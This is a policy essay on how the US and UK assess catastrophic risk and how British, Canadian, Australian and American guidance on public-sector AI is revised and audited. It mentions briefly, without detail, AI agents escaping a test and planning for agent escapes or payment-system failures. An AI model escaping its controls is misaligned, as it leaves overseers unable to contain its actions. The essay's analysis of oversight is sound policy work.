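In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022, requires an assessment of the worst risks. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a year to report to Congress, and must report again every ten years.

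The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires each report to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. Each report must also analyse the most worrying threats one by one, with estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible", and forecast whether risk will rise or fall over ten years. The officials must also explain what limits their ability to assess the risk.

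Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the analysis to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed unclassified research on six threats. RAND publicised the work in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the report to Congress was due.

The six threats turned out to be very unequal in how well anyone can measure them:

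| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Geological records, with gaps |
| Asteroid large enough for global devastation | About once in 10 million years | Geological records and astronomy |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

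The supervolcano figure works out to about 0.2% over the law's 30 years. Willis and colleagues gave no figure for AI because the likelihood depends on human decisions about safety and use, and on many other factors. They thought AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, destabilise governments and infrastructure, or leave people without power over their own future. They couldn't determine with any confidence how much the AI risk would change over the next decade.

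A British project team would have had to give AI a score from 1 to 5. Leaving the number out was more honest, and every register could copy the column on evidence. But officials who have to set a budget must then make their own private guess, as they must with GO-Science's scenarios. Publishing a wide range, as was done for nuclear war, would at least have given people an estimate to challenge.

The assessment listed ways to reduce the likelihood of an AI disaster, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist. Under response and recovery, however, it marked AI as "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes were so uncertain. That now looks like a mistake, because officials can plan to cut off an agent's accounts, restore records from backups and make payments manually without knowing how likely an escape is. By September 2026 Narayan could cite £115 million for two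 British programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to help the government respond to incidents involving agents. RAND's researchers have also kept working on prevention. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used a Delphi study with 24 American experts to look for the most promising measures, since it was still uncertain how well any of them worked.

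After the assessment, the law requires Homeland Security to add an annex to each federal emergency plan, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The planners must assume that power, communications and water have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the military is too busy to help much. The strategy suits AI risks better than the assessment did, because it doesn't depend on the disaster's cause or likelihood.

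FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex, and Homeland Security must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex, and the later deadlines don't start until it is written. It is unclear whether the annex exists or the exercise has taken place. The next full assessment is due in December 2033.

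## How AI ethics guidance for public servants is written, revised and withdrawn

Most officials who use AI will never see a risk register, so a new risk usually changes how a caseworker works with an AI agent only after somebody puts it into guidance. That means noticing that the current text is wrong, drafting a better one and getting it approved. British officials have been doing this since 2016 and have replaced four of the seven main documents they produced.

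### Ten years of British guidance

| Document | Published | Main change | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Science Ethical Framework | May 2016 | Covered data science projects | Withdrawn in June 2018 |
| Data Ethics Framework | June 2018 | New title and seven principles | Rewritten in 2020 |
| Guide to using AI in the public sector | June 2019 | Dealt with AI in particular | Apparently never withdrawn |
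| Data Ethics Framework, new edition | September 2020 | Three principles and five actions | Replaced in December 2025 |
| Generative AI Framework | January 2024 | Ten principles for tools such as chatbots | Replaced in February 2025 |
| AI Playbook | February 2025 | Extended the ten principles to other kinds of AI | Current |
| Data and AI Ethics Framework | December 2025 | Brought AI into the ethics framework | Current |

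Matt Hancock, then minister for the Cabinet Office, published the department's *Data Science Ethical Framework* (2016) as a first version and invited the public and experts to improve it. The 2018 replacement had seven principles, such as knowing the relevant law and using data in proportion to what users need, according to Computer Weekly's *Government updates data ethics framework*. In 2020 officials cut these to transparency, accountability and fairness, and added five actions in the order a project team would take them, from defining the public benefit to considering the wider effects on policy. Teams could also score their own projects, and the UK Government's *Updating the Government Data Ethics Framework* (2020) encouraged them to change their plans and consult an ethics board if they found problems.

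A government review that ended in April 2019 found that public-sector leaders needed to understand AI better and that project teams needed more specific advice. In response, the Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence published separate guidance on AI that June, *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), written for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, covered the ethics. Its main principles were fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Ministers promised in 2021 to update the guide, and the Alan Turing Institute (2024) later expanded Leslie's material into eight workbooks.

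The last update logged on the government's own page for the guide is a case study that officials added in October 2019. Six years later, the page had no withdrawal notice and no pointer to the newer guidance. The 2019 guide therefore seems to remain official guidance, although nobody has maintained it for years.

The UK Government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024) came out nearly 14 months after ChatGPT. Officials called it "incomplete" and "dynamic", and replaced it with the AI Playbook less than 13 months later. The Playbook widened the framework's ten principles to cover AI that doesn't generate text or images, such as a system that flags suspicious claims, and added sections on business cases, user research, governance and managing risk. Officials moved the advice on building AI systems to AI Insights, a separate series of technical articles.

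In December 2025 the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* added privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability to the three principles of 2020. These principles can conflict. To check whether a benefits agent treats ethnic groups fairly, for example, a department needs to know claimants' ethnicity, so it has to hold more sensitive data about them. The government advises departments to consult the people affected, look at legal and human-rights standards and monitor the results. It doesn't rank the principles, so departments have to decide which should take priority.

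The advice on explaining decisions is more specific. A team should work out how much explanation a decision needs before it chooses a technique, because nobody can fully explain why a large language model gave a particular answer. In social care or criminal justice, that might rule out using one, and a team that finds this out only after buying the system has probably wasted its money.

### How officials revise a document

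The 2020 revision of the UK Government's *Data Ethics Framework* is the best documented, because it came with a description of how officials had made it. Officials began by asking people who work with data, in a survey, whether they had used the old framework and, if not, why. The main finding was "little awareness" of it.

The survey found that few people had heard of the framework, and the team responded first with a series of workshops on the text. In each one, officials and outsiders spent a day applying the old framework to a fictional policy. This is a good way to test guidance, because people can approve of a document when they read it and still be unable to use it. The workshops showed that the principles were in the wrong order for a real project and that some terms needed definitions. Still, rewriting the framework was an odd response to low awareness. The team also planned training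 and a network of officials interested in data ethics, which were probably better remedies.

The team then sorted the comments into themes, such as legal requirements and data quality, with help from social researchers. For each theme, they decided which part of the text to change. They tested the new draft with five focus groups of data scientists and policy officials, who wanted some of the actions reordered again. Charles Raab, a professor who studies privacy and regulation, reviewed the draft. After a minister approved it, the Design Council helped with its appearance.

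Officials followed much the same procedure in 2025, but this time they explained why they had started. In March, the data ethics team gave two reasons in the Government Digital Service's *Developing frameworks and tools to support responsible data and AI use* (2025): rapid advances in AI since 2020, and the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called for public services to adopt more AI. More than 100 users across government took part in surveys, workshops and interviews, according to the UK Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). The Turing Institute and Connected by Data, a civil society organisation, provided outside help.

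A hundred users is plenty for finding out what confuses people. If a badly written paragraph confuses 5% of readers, there is a 99.4% chance that it will confuse at least one of 100 typical readers. But users are much less likely to notice that a statement about AI is out of date, because many of them rely on the guidance to tell them what AI can do. Somebody who follows the technology has to check those statements separately.

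The procedure is also slow compared with AI progress. The survey opened in March 2025 and the framework came out nine months later, on 18 December. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figure suggests, it would grow more than fivefold in that time. What the team learned about AI agents at the start could be wrong by publication.

Outside reviewers may not catch this either, since few people know the subject well. Leslie, who wrote the 2019 guide and whose institute helped with the new framework, praised the framework on the government's blog as an anchor for British leadership "for a long time to come". In the same post, the team announced plans to update it within about six months. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, now chairs GDS's Responsible AI Advisory Panel. These are sensible choices from a small field, but experts who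 work together for years can come to overlook the same things.

The GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met in March 2026 and works closely with the team behind the ethics framework, could become a more regular form of outside review. *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (Government Digital Service, 2026) lists gaps in current guidance that members discussed in June, including the experience of workers and citizens, and whether the wider public sector has the capacity to use AI responsibly. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes how hard it is to test a language model's answers, even when the model looks up official documents first. One reason is that public bodies often have no collection of past questions with good and bad answers to test it against.

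That last observation is specific enough to turn into guidance. GDS could tell departments to collect, say, 200 real queries with correct answers before they buy a chatbot. But the panel is a pilot, and Tennison said it is not a governance body and can't vouch for how public bodies behave. The panel plans to publish a final report at the end of its first term.

The last step is to withdraw the old text. The government normally leaves a withdrawn document online with a notice at the top that names its replacement. This is better than deleting it, because someone who challenges a decision from 2024 may need to see the guidance officials had at the time. Sometimes officials redirect the old link instead. The link to the seventh principle of the 2018 framework, on embedding data use responsibly, now leads to the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*. Withdrawal takes a few minutes, but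 it is easy to forget when the office that wrote a document has closed, as happened with the 2019 guide after the Office for AI closed.

### What prompts a revision elsewhere

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets binding rules for federal departments that use software to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. It took effect in April 2019, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) still called for an automatic review every six months. On that schedule, the government would have completed eight reviews by April 2023, but it carried out three.

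Officials used the first review to strengthen the rules on transparency and quality assurance, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. In the second, they wrote guidelines to help departments interpret the rules. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* went further, recommending that the rules cover departments' internal services as well as services to the public. This would bring in tools such as software that sorts applicants for government jobs. The report also recommended that departments test models as well as data for bias. Testing only the data would miss cases where the data is fair but the model is not.

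The third review also addressed the unrealistic timetable, proposing a review every two years and letting the government's chief information officer request extra ones. The two-year interval is now in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Combining scheduled and extra reviews is a good design because the scheduled ones start without anyone having to argue for them, and the extra ones allow a response to a serious surprise before the next scheduled date. However, the extra reviews depend on the chief information officer hearing about the surprise.

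The fourth review began in summer 2024 and led to amendments on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials made systems and their effects more transparent, made senior managers more accountable, and improved testing and monitoring. They also added more detailed questions to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that departments fill in about a planned system.

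Australia updates its policy on government use of AI in numbered versions rather than on a fixed timetable. *New Policy for the Use of AI in Government* (2024), finance minister Katy Gallagher's August announcement of the policy, included the principle "evolve and integrate", meaning that the policy would adapt to new technology through feedback from across government. The first version took effect that September, and version 2.0 followed on 15 December 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*. The version numbers let an auditor see which rules a project team was supposed to follow.

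Agencies must now assess the risk of every use of AI at the design stage, and riskier uses need a fuller impact assessment. According to APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, agencies must also report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). Those reports could help the DTA decide when to revise the policy. For example, if 20 agencies reported that they wanted AI agents to approve small payments, the DTA would know it needed a rule on payments before such use became widespread.

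The agency's account of the changes is mostly about adoption. An official quoted by the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) said the latest policy gave government the clarity, structure and safeguards it needed to adopt AI at scale. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) was also planning an AI Review Committee that would examine sensitive cases and offer guidance on emerging risks. The weakness of the Australian approach is that it sets no deadline for the policy to "evolve", so a busy agency can always decide that practice doesn't demand a new version yet.

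In the United States, an election prompted the main revision. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued a memorandum in March 2024 on how federal agencies should manage AI, and another that autumn on buying it. In January 2025 President Trump, back in office, ordered the budget office to revise both within 60 days. It issued the replacements on 3 April, 70 days after the order. The Government Office for Science says American policy more widely has shifted from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" approach.

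Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of how they use AI, and test high-risk systems before using them. The budget office merged two categories, AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, into one called "high-impact AI". In December 2025 it issued a memorandum on buying language models that meet the president's requirements for "unbiased" AI. The memorandum also followed a presidential order, so politics again determined the timing.

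The gaps between versions differ a lot:

| Guidance | Older version | Newer version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American memoranda on using AI | March 2024 | April 2025 | 12 months |
| British guidance on generative AI, then the Playbook | January 2024 | February 2025 | 13 months |
| Australian policy | September 2024 | December 2025 | 15 months |
| Canadian directive | April 2023 | June 2025 | 26 months |
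| British ethics framework | September 2020 | December 2025 | 63 months |

The quickest revision had the least to do with what AI could do. A new president can get guidance rewritten in ten weeks because nobody has to be persuaded that a revision is due, but that leaves little time for workshops. The British ethics framework went the longest without revision, a period that included ChatGPT's release and its first three years of use. A fixed two-year review schedule would have required someone to look at it in 2022 and 2024.

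### A sentence that went out of date

The first of the ten principles in the UK government's Playbook is to know what AI is and what its limitations are. Under this principle, the Playbook states that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness", and a copy from August 2026 still contained that sentence. Two months earlier, the Government Office for Science had written that AI systems could now "reason" before acting, meaning they could work through a chain of steps to solve harder problems.

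The live text may have been newer than the copy, because stored pages can lag. For instance, a March 2026 copy of the page for the UK Government's *AI Insights* (2025) shows no change after April 2025, but an outside site that tracks changes to government pages recorded a new article there in December 2025. Still, the government's page for the Playbook (UK Government, 2025) listed no update after 10 February 2025 in a copy from a year later, so the sentence probably stood for at least a year.

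It was already doubtful when the Playbook came out, because OpenAI had released its first "reasoning" model five months earlier, in September 2024. In the Playbook's defence, people disagree about whether these models really reason, and the Government Office for Science put "reasoning" in quotation marks. Whatever the answer, an official deciding how much access to give an agent needs to know whether it can plan and carry out a job with many steps, and by 2026 agents plainly could.

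A public servant who believes the Playbook might let an agent open every case file, assuming it couldn't work out how to combine them in a way nobody intended. Or she might reject a system that could have cleared a backlog of simple claims. The word "currently" doesn't help her much, because it has no date and she may be reading it 18 months later.

It is more likely that nobody had the job of checking the existing guidance against new findings about AI than that the two offices were out of touch. Both were in DSIT at the time, and the Playbook's acknowledgements thank the Government Office for Science for its help.

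The UK Government has published a better version of the principle, but in a less authoritative place. On the AI Knowledge Hub, a website for public-sector teams, it gives a shorter version of the ten principles that omits the claim about reasoning. Instead, it tells officials that AI outputs are not always accurate and that they must verify them and manage any harm. This would have been good advice in 2023, and it doesn't depend on what the latest model can do.

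The UK Government describes the hub's material as a practical summary, not as authoritative guidance. According to its *How-tos and resources*, the hub's pages "complement and update" the Playbook, but in July 2026 several of them, including the one on understanding AI, were still labelled "draft from playbook". An official who found both versions of the first principle would have good reason to trust the older one, in the Playbook, because it has higher status.

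### Stable principles and too many documents

The principles of fairness and accountability have hardly needed changing since 2019, but statements about what AI can do have become outdated much faster. The 2020 ethics framework used the 2019 guide's definition of AI, which included the ability "to perform repetitive tasks with data" without constant human guidance. The framework remained in place until December 2025, by which time people were using AI agents to write whole programs. The obvious solution is to put the principles in one document that changes rarely and the facts about AI in another that changes often.

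Britain has partly done this. The Government Digital Service's *AI Insights* promised a new technical article every two months to accompany the Playbook. On 22 April 2025, ten weeks after the Playbook came out, officials added four documents on agents. That was much faster than the ethics framework, which took nine months.

The articles are more technical than the Playbook, and some require a little mathematics. An engineer may well read about "agentic RAG", in which an agent looks up documents before it answers, but the manager who decides whether to give the agent access to case files probably won't. So the fast updates mostly reach engineers, while managers rely on the Playbook, which is updated more slowly. A dated half-page for managers on what agents can do, checked every three months, would fill that gap with little effort.

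Updating everything often would be a mistake, because readers have to spend time on every revision. If 10,000 officials each spent half an hour rereading a document six times a year, that would take 30,000 hours, or about a year's full-time work for 18 people. If they instead read a two-minute note on what had changed each time, it would take about 2,000 hours. Frequent changes also complicate contracts, because a supplier that agrees to follow "the guidance" for two years needs to know which edition applies.

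Officials' bigger complaint is about the number of documents. Before the 2025 revision, GDS found that the volume and variety of guidance, and poor signposting, made it hard for people to know what to follow. It aimed to merge existing documents where possible. The revised ethics framework is better, but it is designed to complement the Playbook and other tools, and it explicitly doesn't replace departments' own guidance.

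A team planning an AI agent for benefits could now reasonably consult the ethics framework, its self-assessment tool, the Playbook, the AI Insights documents on agents, the standard for publishing transparency records, the risk toolkit from September 2026 and its own department's rules. Analysts also have the Government Analysis Function's list to work through, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*. Some repetition is harmless, but when a statement goes out of date, someone has to correct it everywhere it appears.

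A department can still benefit from having its own guidance. The Ministry of Justice's *Principles to Practice* (2025) introduced a framework that the ministry had written with the Turing Institute, partly because automated decisions in criminal justice are especially hard to explain and govern. Examples about prisons help a prison official more than a general rule about fairness does. Several central documents for the same reader are harder to justify.

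One official remedy has been to publish indexes, but those also need updating. The UK Government's *Data ethics and AI guidance landscape* lists 11 British documents to give public servants "clarity". In a copy from August 2026, the newest entry was from June 2020. The copy dated the latest ethics framework to August 2018, missing two later editions, and omitted the Playbook. GDS has since created a Guidance Hub and then, in May 2025, the AI Knowledge Hub, but the old index does not direct officials to either.

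The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* set April 2026 as the date for an interactive version of the ethics framework and for new advice in the Playbook on buying AI. It is unclear whether these appeared, or whether the updated framework promised for the first half of 2026 did. An interactive version could considerably reduce the reading if teams entered what they were building and saw only the parts that applied.

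### Whether a scan has ever prompted a revision

No government discussed here has publicly shown that a scan for new AI risks caused it to revise its guidance. British officials have attributed their revisions to the pace of change in AI, growing interest in it and the government's plans to use more of it. They haven't cited a particular AISI test, AI risk register entry or scenario. The Playbook's acknowledgements name GCHQ but not AISI.

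Canada comes closest to revising its guidance in response to scanning for risks. Officials carried out literature reviews and "jurisdictional and legal scans" to decide what the directive's fourth review should cover, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. A jurisdictional scan usually means looking at what other governments have done, so it can find a good rule from abroad but not a danger that no government has noticed. The review was already due, so the scans influenced its content but not its timing.

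The British articles on agents were early, coming out 15 months before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026. When GDS launched the series, it described agents simply as one of several interesting topics its staff were researching. Perhaps technically minded editors who follow the news can spot the most obvious developments without a formal scan. They would be less likely to hear about a confidential test result, or about a fault that three departments had each seen once.

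Scanning may also influence guidance without leaving a public trace. While AISI and GDS were both in DSIT, a phone call between them could have led to an edit. But unless officials record why they changed the guidance, nobody can tell whether scanning helps or which kinds of signal are worth passing on. The government already lists updates on its guidance pages, usually in a line such as "added the following documents". Officials could add the reason for each update, for example "removed the claim that AI lacks reasoning, after the June 2026 scenarios report".

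## Whether public bodies follow the guidance

To check whether public bodies follow new guidance, governments rely mainly on those bodies' own accounts of how they use AI, with occasional audits.

### Who fills in the form and who checks it

A transparency record is a published description of one algorithmic tool that a public body uses, while an inventory lists all of an organisation's AI uses. Project teams can also assess themselves against the guidance, submit their plans to an internal board or undergo an outside audit.

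| Method | Who fills it in | Who checks it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency record (UK) | The body using the tool | Officials who approve digital spending | They can hold back money for a new tool |
| Inventory (US) | Each federal agency | The White House budget office and, at times, Congress's auditors | Mostly criticism, though agencies must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards |
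| Self-assessment | The project team | Often nobody outside the department | The team should change its plans |
| Internal review | The project team | Senior officials, sometimes with outside advisers | They can refuse approval or ask for changes |
| Outside audit | The auditor, using the body's files | The auditor | Usually public criticism; a data protection regulator can also impose penalties |

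Internal review rules can be very strict. The Executive Office's *AQW 48759/22-27* (2026), a written answer to the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes a department where one senior official must approve every use of AI, with help from data protection and security staff. Somebody should therefore know about each use, but an official who wants a chatbot to summarise a report needs the same person's approval as a team buying an AI agent, so some officials will probably not bother to ask.

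### From 33 records to 125

The UK government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, its template for transparency records, in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use it. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the requirement also covers arm's-length public bodies that deliver frontline services or deal directly with the public.

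A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. An AI agent that assesses benefits claims would need one, but software that only takes meeting minutes would not. The government encourages but does not require councils and police forces to publish records, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*.

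Few government bodies used the transparency standard early on, according to the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), the main study from that period. The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed government bodies and got 87 replies. Of those that replied, 37% (about 32 bodies) had deployed AI and 21% had an AI strategy.

A year later MPs made the same complaint. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) counted only 33 records as of January 2025. Officials from DSIT, which then ran the standard, agreed there should be more. The committee concluded that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust and doubted that DSIT had enough leverage over other departments.

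The number of records then rose. In May, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced 26 records from central government and 10 from devolved and local government over the previous few months. Two DSIT ministers later gave Parliament conflicting totals. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, reported over 70 records in July, but Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, reported over 36 in November. The November figure equals the sum of May's 26 and 10, so the earlier number of new records was probably mistaken for the total. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

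The main pressure on departments is financial. The government's June 2025 reply to the MPs, HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), said that officials who approve digital spending above certain thresholds now check AI projects against the standard. In *Government Departments*, Murray (2026) added that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives the money, and confirmed that the standard is government policy, not law.

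Requiring teams to promise a published record before they receive funding works best for large new purchases. It could easily miss an AI agent that a supplier adds to software the department already pays for, because nobody has to request a budget. A team can also take the money and never publish the record unless someone checks later.

The government met its target for the end of 2025, according to the OECD article. Departments had published records for all the tools within the standard's scope that they had identified by March 2025. The target left out arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department found or bought after March. It also depended on departments knowing which tools they had.

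Central government can't easily check that, because departments don't have to report every AI tool to it. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether there was a register of AI systems across government, Murray pointed to the transparency records. The number of tools has probably grown a lot. *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*, from Compare the Cloud, reports that 63% of departments now have an AI strategy, up from 35% in 2025. Without knowing how many tools need records, nobody can tell whether the rise from 33 to 125 records means that a larger or smaller share of those tools is covered.

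Few public bodies outside central government appear to publish transparency records. The official register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed 37 organisations in June 2026. Nine of them were councils, while England alone has more than 300 councils.

### What a low count can hide

A department with few records may have tools that it isn't using, tools that are exempt, or tools that it should have reported and didn't. Only the last is a breach of the rules. In this invented example, two departments have each published five records:

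| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools it has built or bought | 40 | 40 |
| Not in use | 20 | 5 |
| In use, but exempt or outside the standard's scope | 15 | 15 |
| In use and needing a record | 5 | 20 |
| Records published | 5 | 5 |
| Records missing | 0 | 15 |

Departments A and B have each published five records, which is everything required of Department A but only a quarter of what Department B should have published.

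The 125 records published in the British register may include tools that nobody uses, because the register has labels for each stage of a project, from "pre-deployment" to "retired". Counting only live tools requires filtering the records by stage.

Departments often have good reasons for exemptions. If a department published exactly what its fraud software flags, fraudsters would adjust their claims. The guidance allows public bodies to withhold information that could endanger safety, prejudice law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people game a system. In a case before the information regulator (ICO), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) cited a broader rule of thumb that public bodies generally needn't publish anything they could refuse to release under information law. Departments could still publish the number of exempt tools and the grounds for each exemption,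 which would help the public tell deliberate exemptions from failures to publish, without helping fraudsters.

Australian researchers have tried to make this distinction from outside. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that tracks Australian government agencies' AI transparency statements and records whether each agency has published one, has not yet published one or is exempt. The researchers call the classification a best-effort reading of each agency's obligations.

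Australia's official figures look much better than Britain's. In March 2026 the DTA (2026) announced that all 94 agencies bound by its transparency standard had published statements. But an Australian statement outlines an agency's general approach to AI, so it can cover dozens of tools. In response to a freedom of information request, the Department of Finance (2026) listed 34 AI uses active at the end of May and the level of the official responsible for each.

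Such requests don't always work. The Scottish Government turned down a request for its evaluations and audits of AI systems because the information was spread across departments and finding it would cost more than £600. The refusal was lawful, but it suggests nobody at the centre could quickly look up how well those systems were working.

Unreported AI tools are the hardest to count, but a department can estimate their number by comparing two lists. Suppose purchasing records show 30 AI tools, a staff survey finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The survey found 12 of the 30 purchased tools, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the department's tools, the total is 20 / 0.4 = 50. The two lists contain 38 different tools (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 are on neither.

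The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to be on the other. Large, well-known systems tend to be on both, which makes the estimate too low, so the department should treat 12 as a minimum.

### Asking public bodies directly

The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, reviewed public-sector AI in 2020. It recommended that public bodies publish a statement on how their AI complied with the law before using it on the public, and that the government make impact assessments compulsory and public. In July 2023 the committee wrote to 31 public bodies and 49 regulators to ask what they had done. Its follow-up report, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, summarises replies from 13 of the public bodies, including one nil return, and 25 of the regulators.

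Only 13 of the 31 bodies replied, so even a good result would reveal little about the whole group. If ten of the 13 had a board that reviewed AI projects, the total across all 31 could be anywhere from 10 (32%) to 28 (90%), depending on the 18 that didn't reply. It would probably be nearer the lower end, since a body with good arrangements has more reason to reply.

The replies also mostly describe committees and plans. The Ministry of Defence had an ethics panel, the tax authority a data science and AI board, and DWP an AI steering board. DWP was still developing a live list of the AI systems it used. None of this shows whether a board ever stopped a project or made a team change one. A yearly count of projects approved, amended and refused would be more informative than a description of the board.

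The Ministry of Justice gave the most useful reply because it included an outside assessment. The Government Internal Audit Agency had found good practice in the ministry's data ethics and risk assessment, but recommended more work on its AI strategy and its approach to managing risk.

Most of the regulators set expectations for AI use and did not directly control it. Only a handful had powers to audit and punish. The ICO has some of the strongest powers. It can audit how an organisation handles personal data, including with AI, without the organisation's consent, and it can issue penalties. It can do much less when an AI agent breaks a payment system without misusing anyone's data.

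### American and Dutch auditors

In the United States, the Advancing American AI Act requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* welcomed the Treasury's latest inventory as a step towards transparency. That inventory lists sixty uses in the tax service alone, nearly half the number of records on the whole British register. The comparison slightly favours the United States, because its inventories include internal tools that the British standard leaves out.

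The law requires these inventories, but that hasn't made them accurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined them in December 2023. Twenty of the 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 inventories had missing or inaccurate information. In July 2025 GAO reported that AI uses at 11 agencies had roughly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, and that generative AI uses had grown from 32 to 282. Some of that growth may have come from better reporting, as can happen with any count that agencies produce themselves.

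In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had and checked the answers against the public algorithm register, a comparison that is missing in Britain. The organisations named 433 systems, of which only 5%, about 22, were on the register. They had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems in use. The true number of systems was probably higher, because the court relied on organisations to name their own. Not every unregistered system was a breach, because some were experiments and registration was not yet a legal duty.

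Two years earlier, the Dutch auditors had examined nine government algorithms in detail, including one the police used to predict where crime would happen. Six failed to meet basic requirements, with problems that included poor checks for bias and weak security. Nine algorithms are too few to estimate a failure rate across the whole government. But because the auditors looked at how each one worked, they could tell its owner what to fix, which they could not have done from a survey.

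### Why a completed form isn't enough

A public body can fill in a transparency record truthfully and still treat people unfairly. Suppose a department uses software to pick out benefits claims for fraud checks. Its record explains that the team tested the software and that it wrongly flags 2.6% of honest claimants. Here are the invented figures behind that answer:

| Honest claimants | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
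|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the UK | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Born elsewhere | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 260 | 2.6% |

Honest claimants born abroad are four times as likely to face an investigation, although the answer on the form is correct. Something similar has happened in practice. In 2024 a legal charity used a freedom of information request to obtain DWP's own fairness analysis of software that vetted claims for universal credit advance payments. The analysis found a statistically significant difference in outcomes between groups. DWP argued that a person always made the final decision.

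Human review is just as hard to judge from a form, because the approvals look the same whether an official examined each claim or rubber-stamped it. Another problem with self-assessments is that a team under pressure to launch is scoring its own work.

Better evidence would come from the system's results. For the fraud software, that means error rates for each group, the share of challenged decisions that officials later reversed, and a log of what changed after each complaint. A low number of challenges isn't reassuring by itself, because people can't challenge a decision if they don't know that software influenced it.

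An auditor can detect skipped reviews from a small sample. If officials skip a proper review in 10% of cases, 30 randomly chosen files have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of those cases. The auditor has to choose the files, because a department that picks its own will send good ones. She also needs a way to recognise a skipped review, such as a record of how long the official had the file open.

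The Government Digital Service analysed published transparency records in March 2026 to judge how well they increased public understanding and trust, according to its *Working in the open*. But trust is a poor measure of ethical use, because a well-written record could raise trust in a bad tool. An honest record could also lower trust, even if the tool works better than the officials it replaced.

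Central government can make a similar mistake when it checks its own progress. The Public Accounts Committee had asked for senior officials' appointment letters to include responsibility for digital services. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported that DSIT declared this recommendation "closed" in late 2025, although it had left the details to departments and wasn't monitoring whether they complied. Guidance on reporting AI performance in departments' annual reports has been delayed from June to December 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The government's planned measures include AI adoption, so a department could look good in its annual report simply by using more AI.

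### Binding duties or light guidance

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the law strengthened. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) describes the current law as "patchy and confused" and warns that some people harmed by AI will be unable to get redress. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. A council that buys an AI tool may not know enough about it to complete a transparency record. Murray told Parliament that suppliers must provide enough information for the records, but with exemptions for commercial secrets.

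The same month, Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) made a similar demand, with support from Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs. The transparency standard is only policy, and the department that enforced it has since been broken up. A law could cover councils and police forces, and give claimants a right they could rely on in court. It would also be harder to neglect after a reorganisation.

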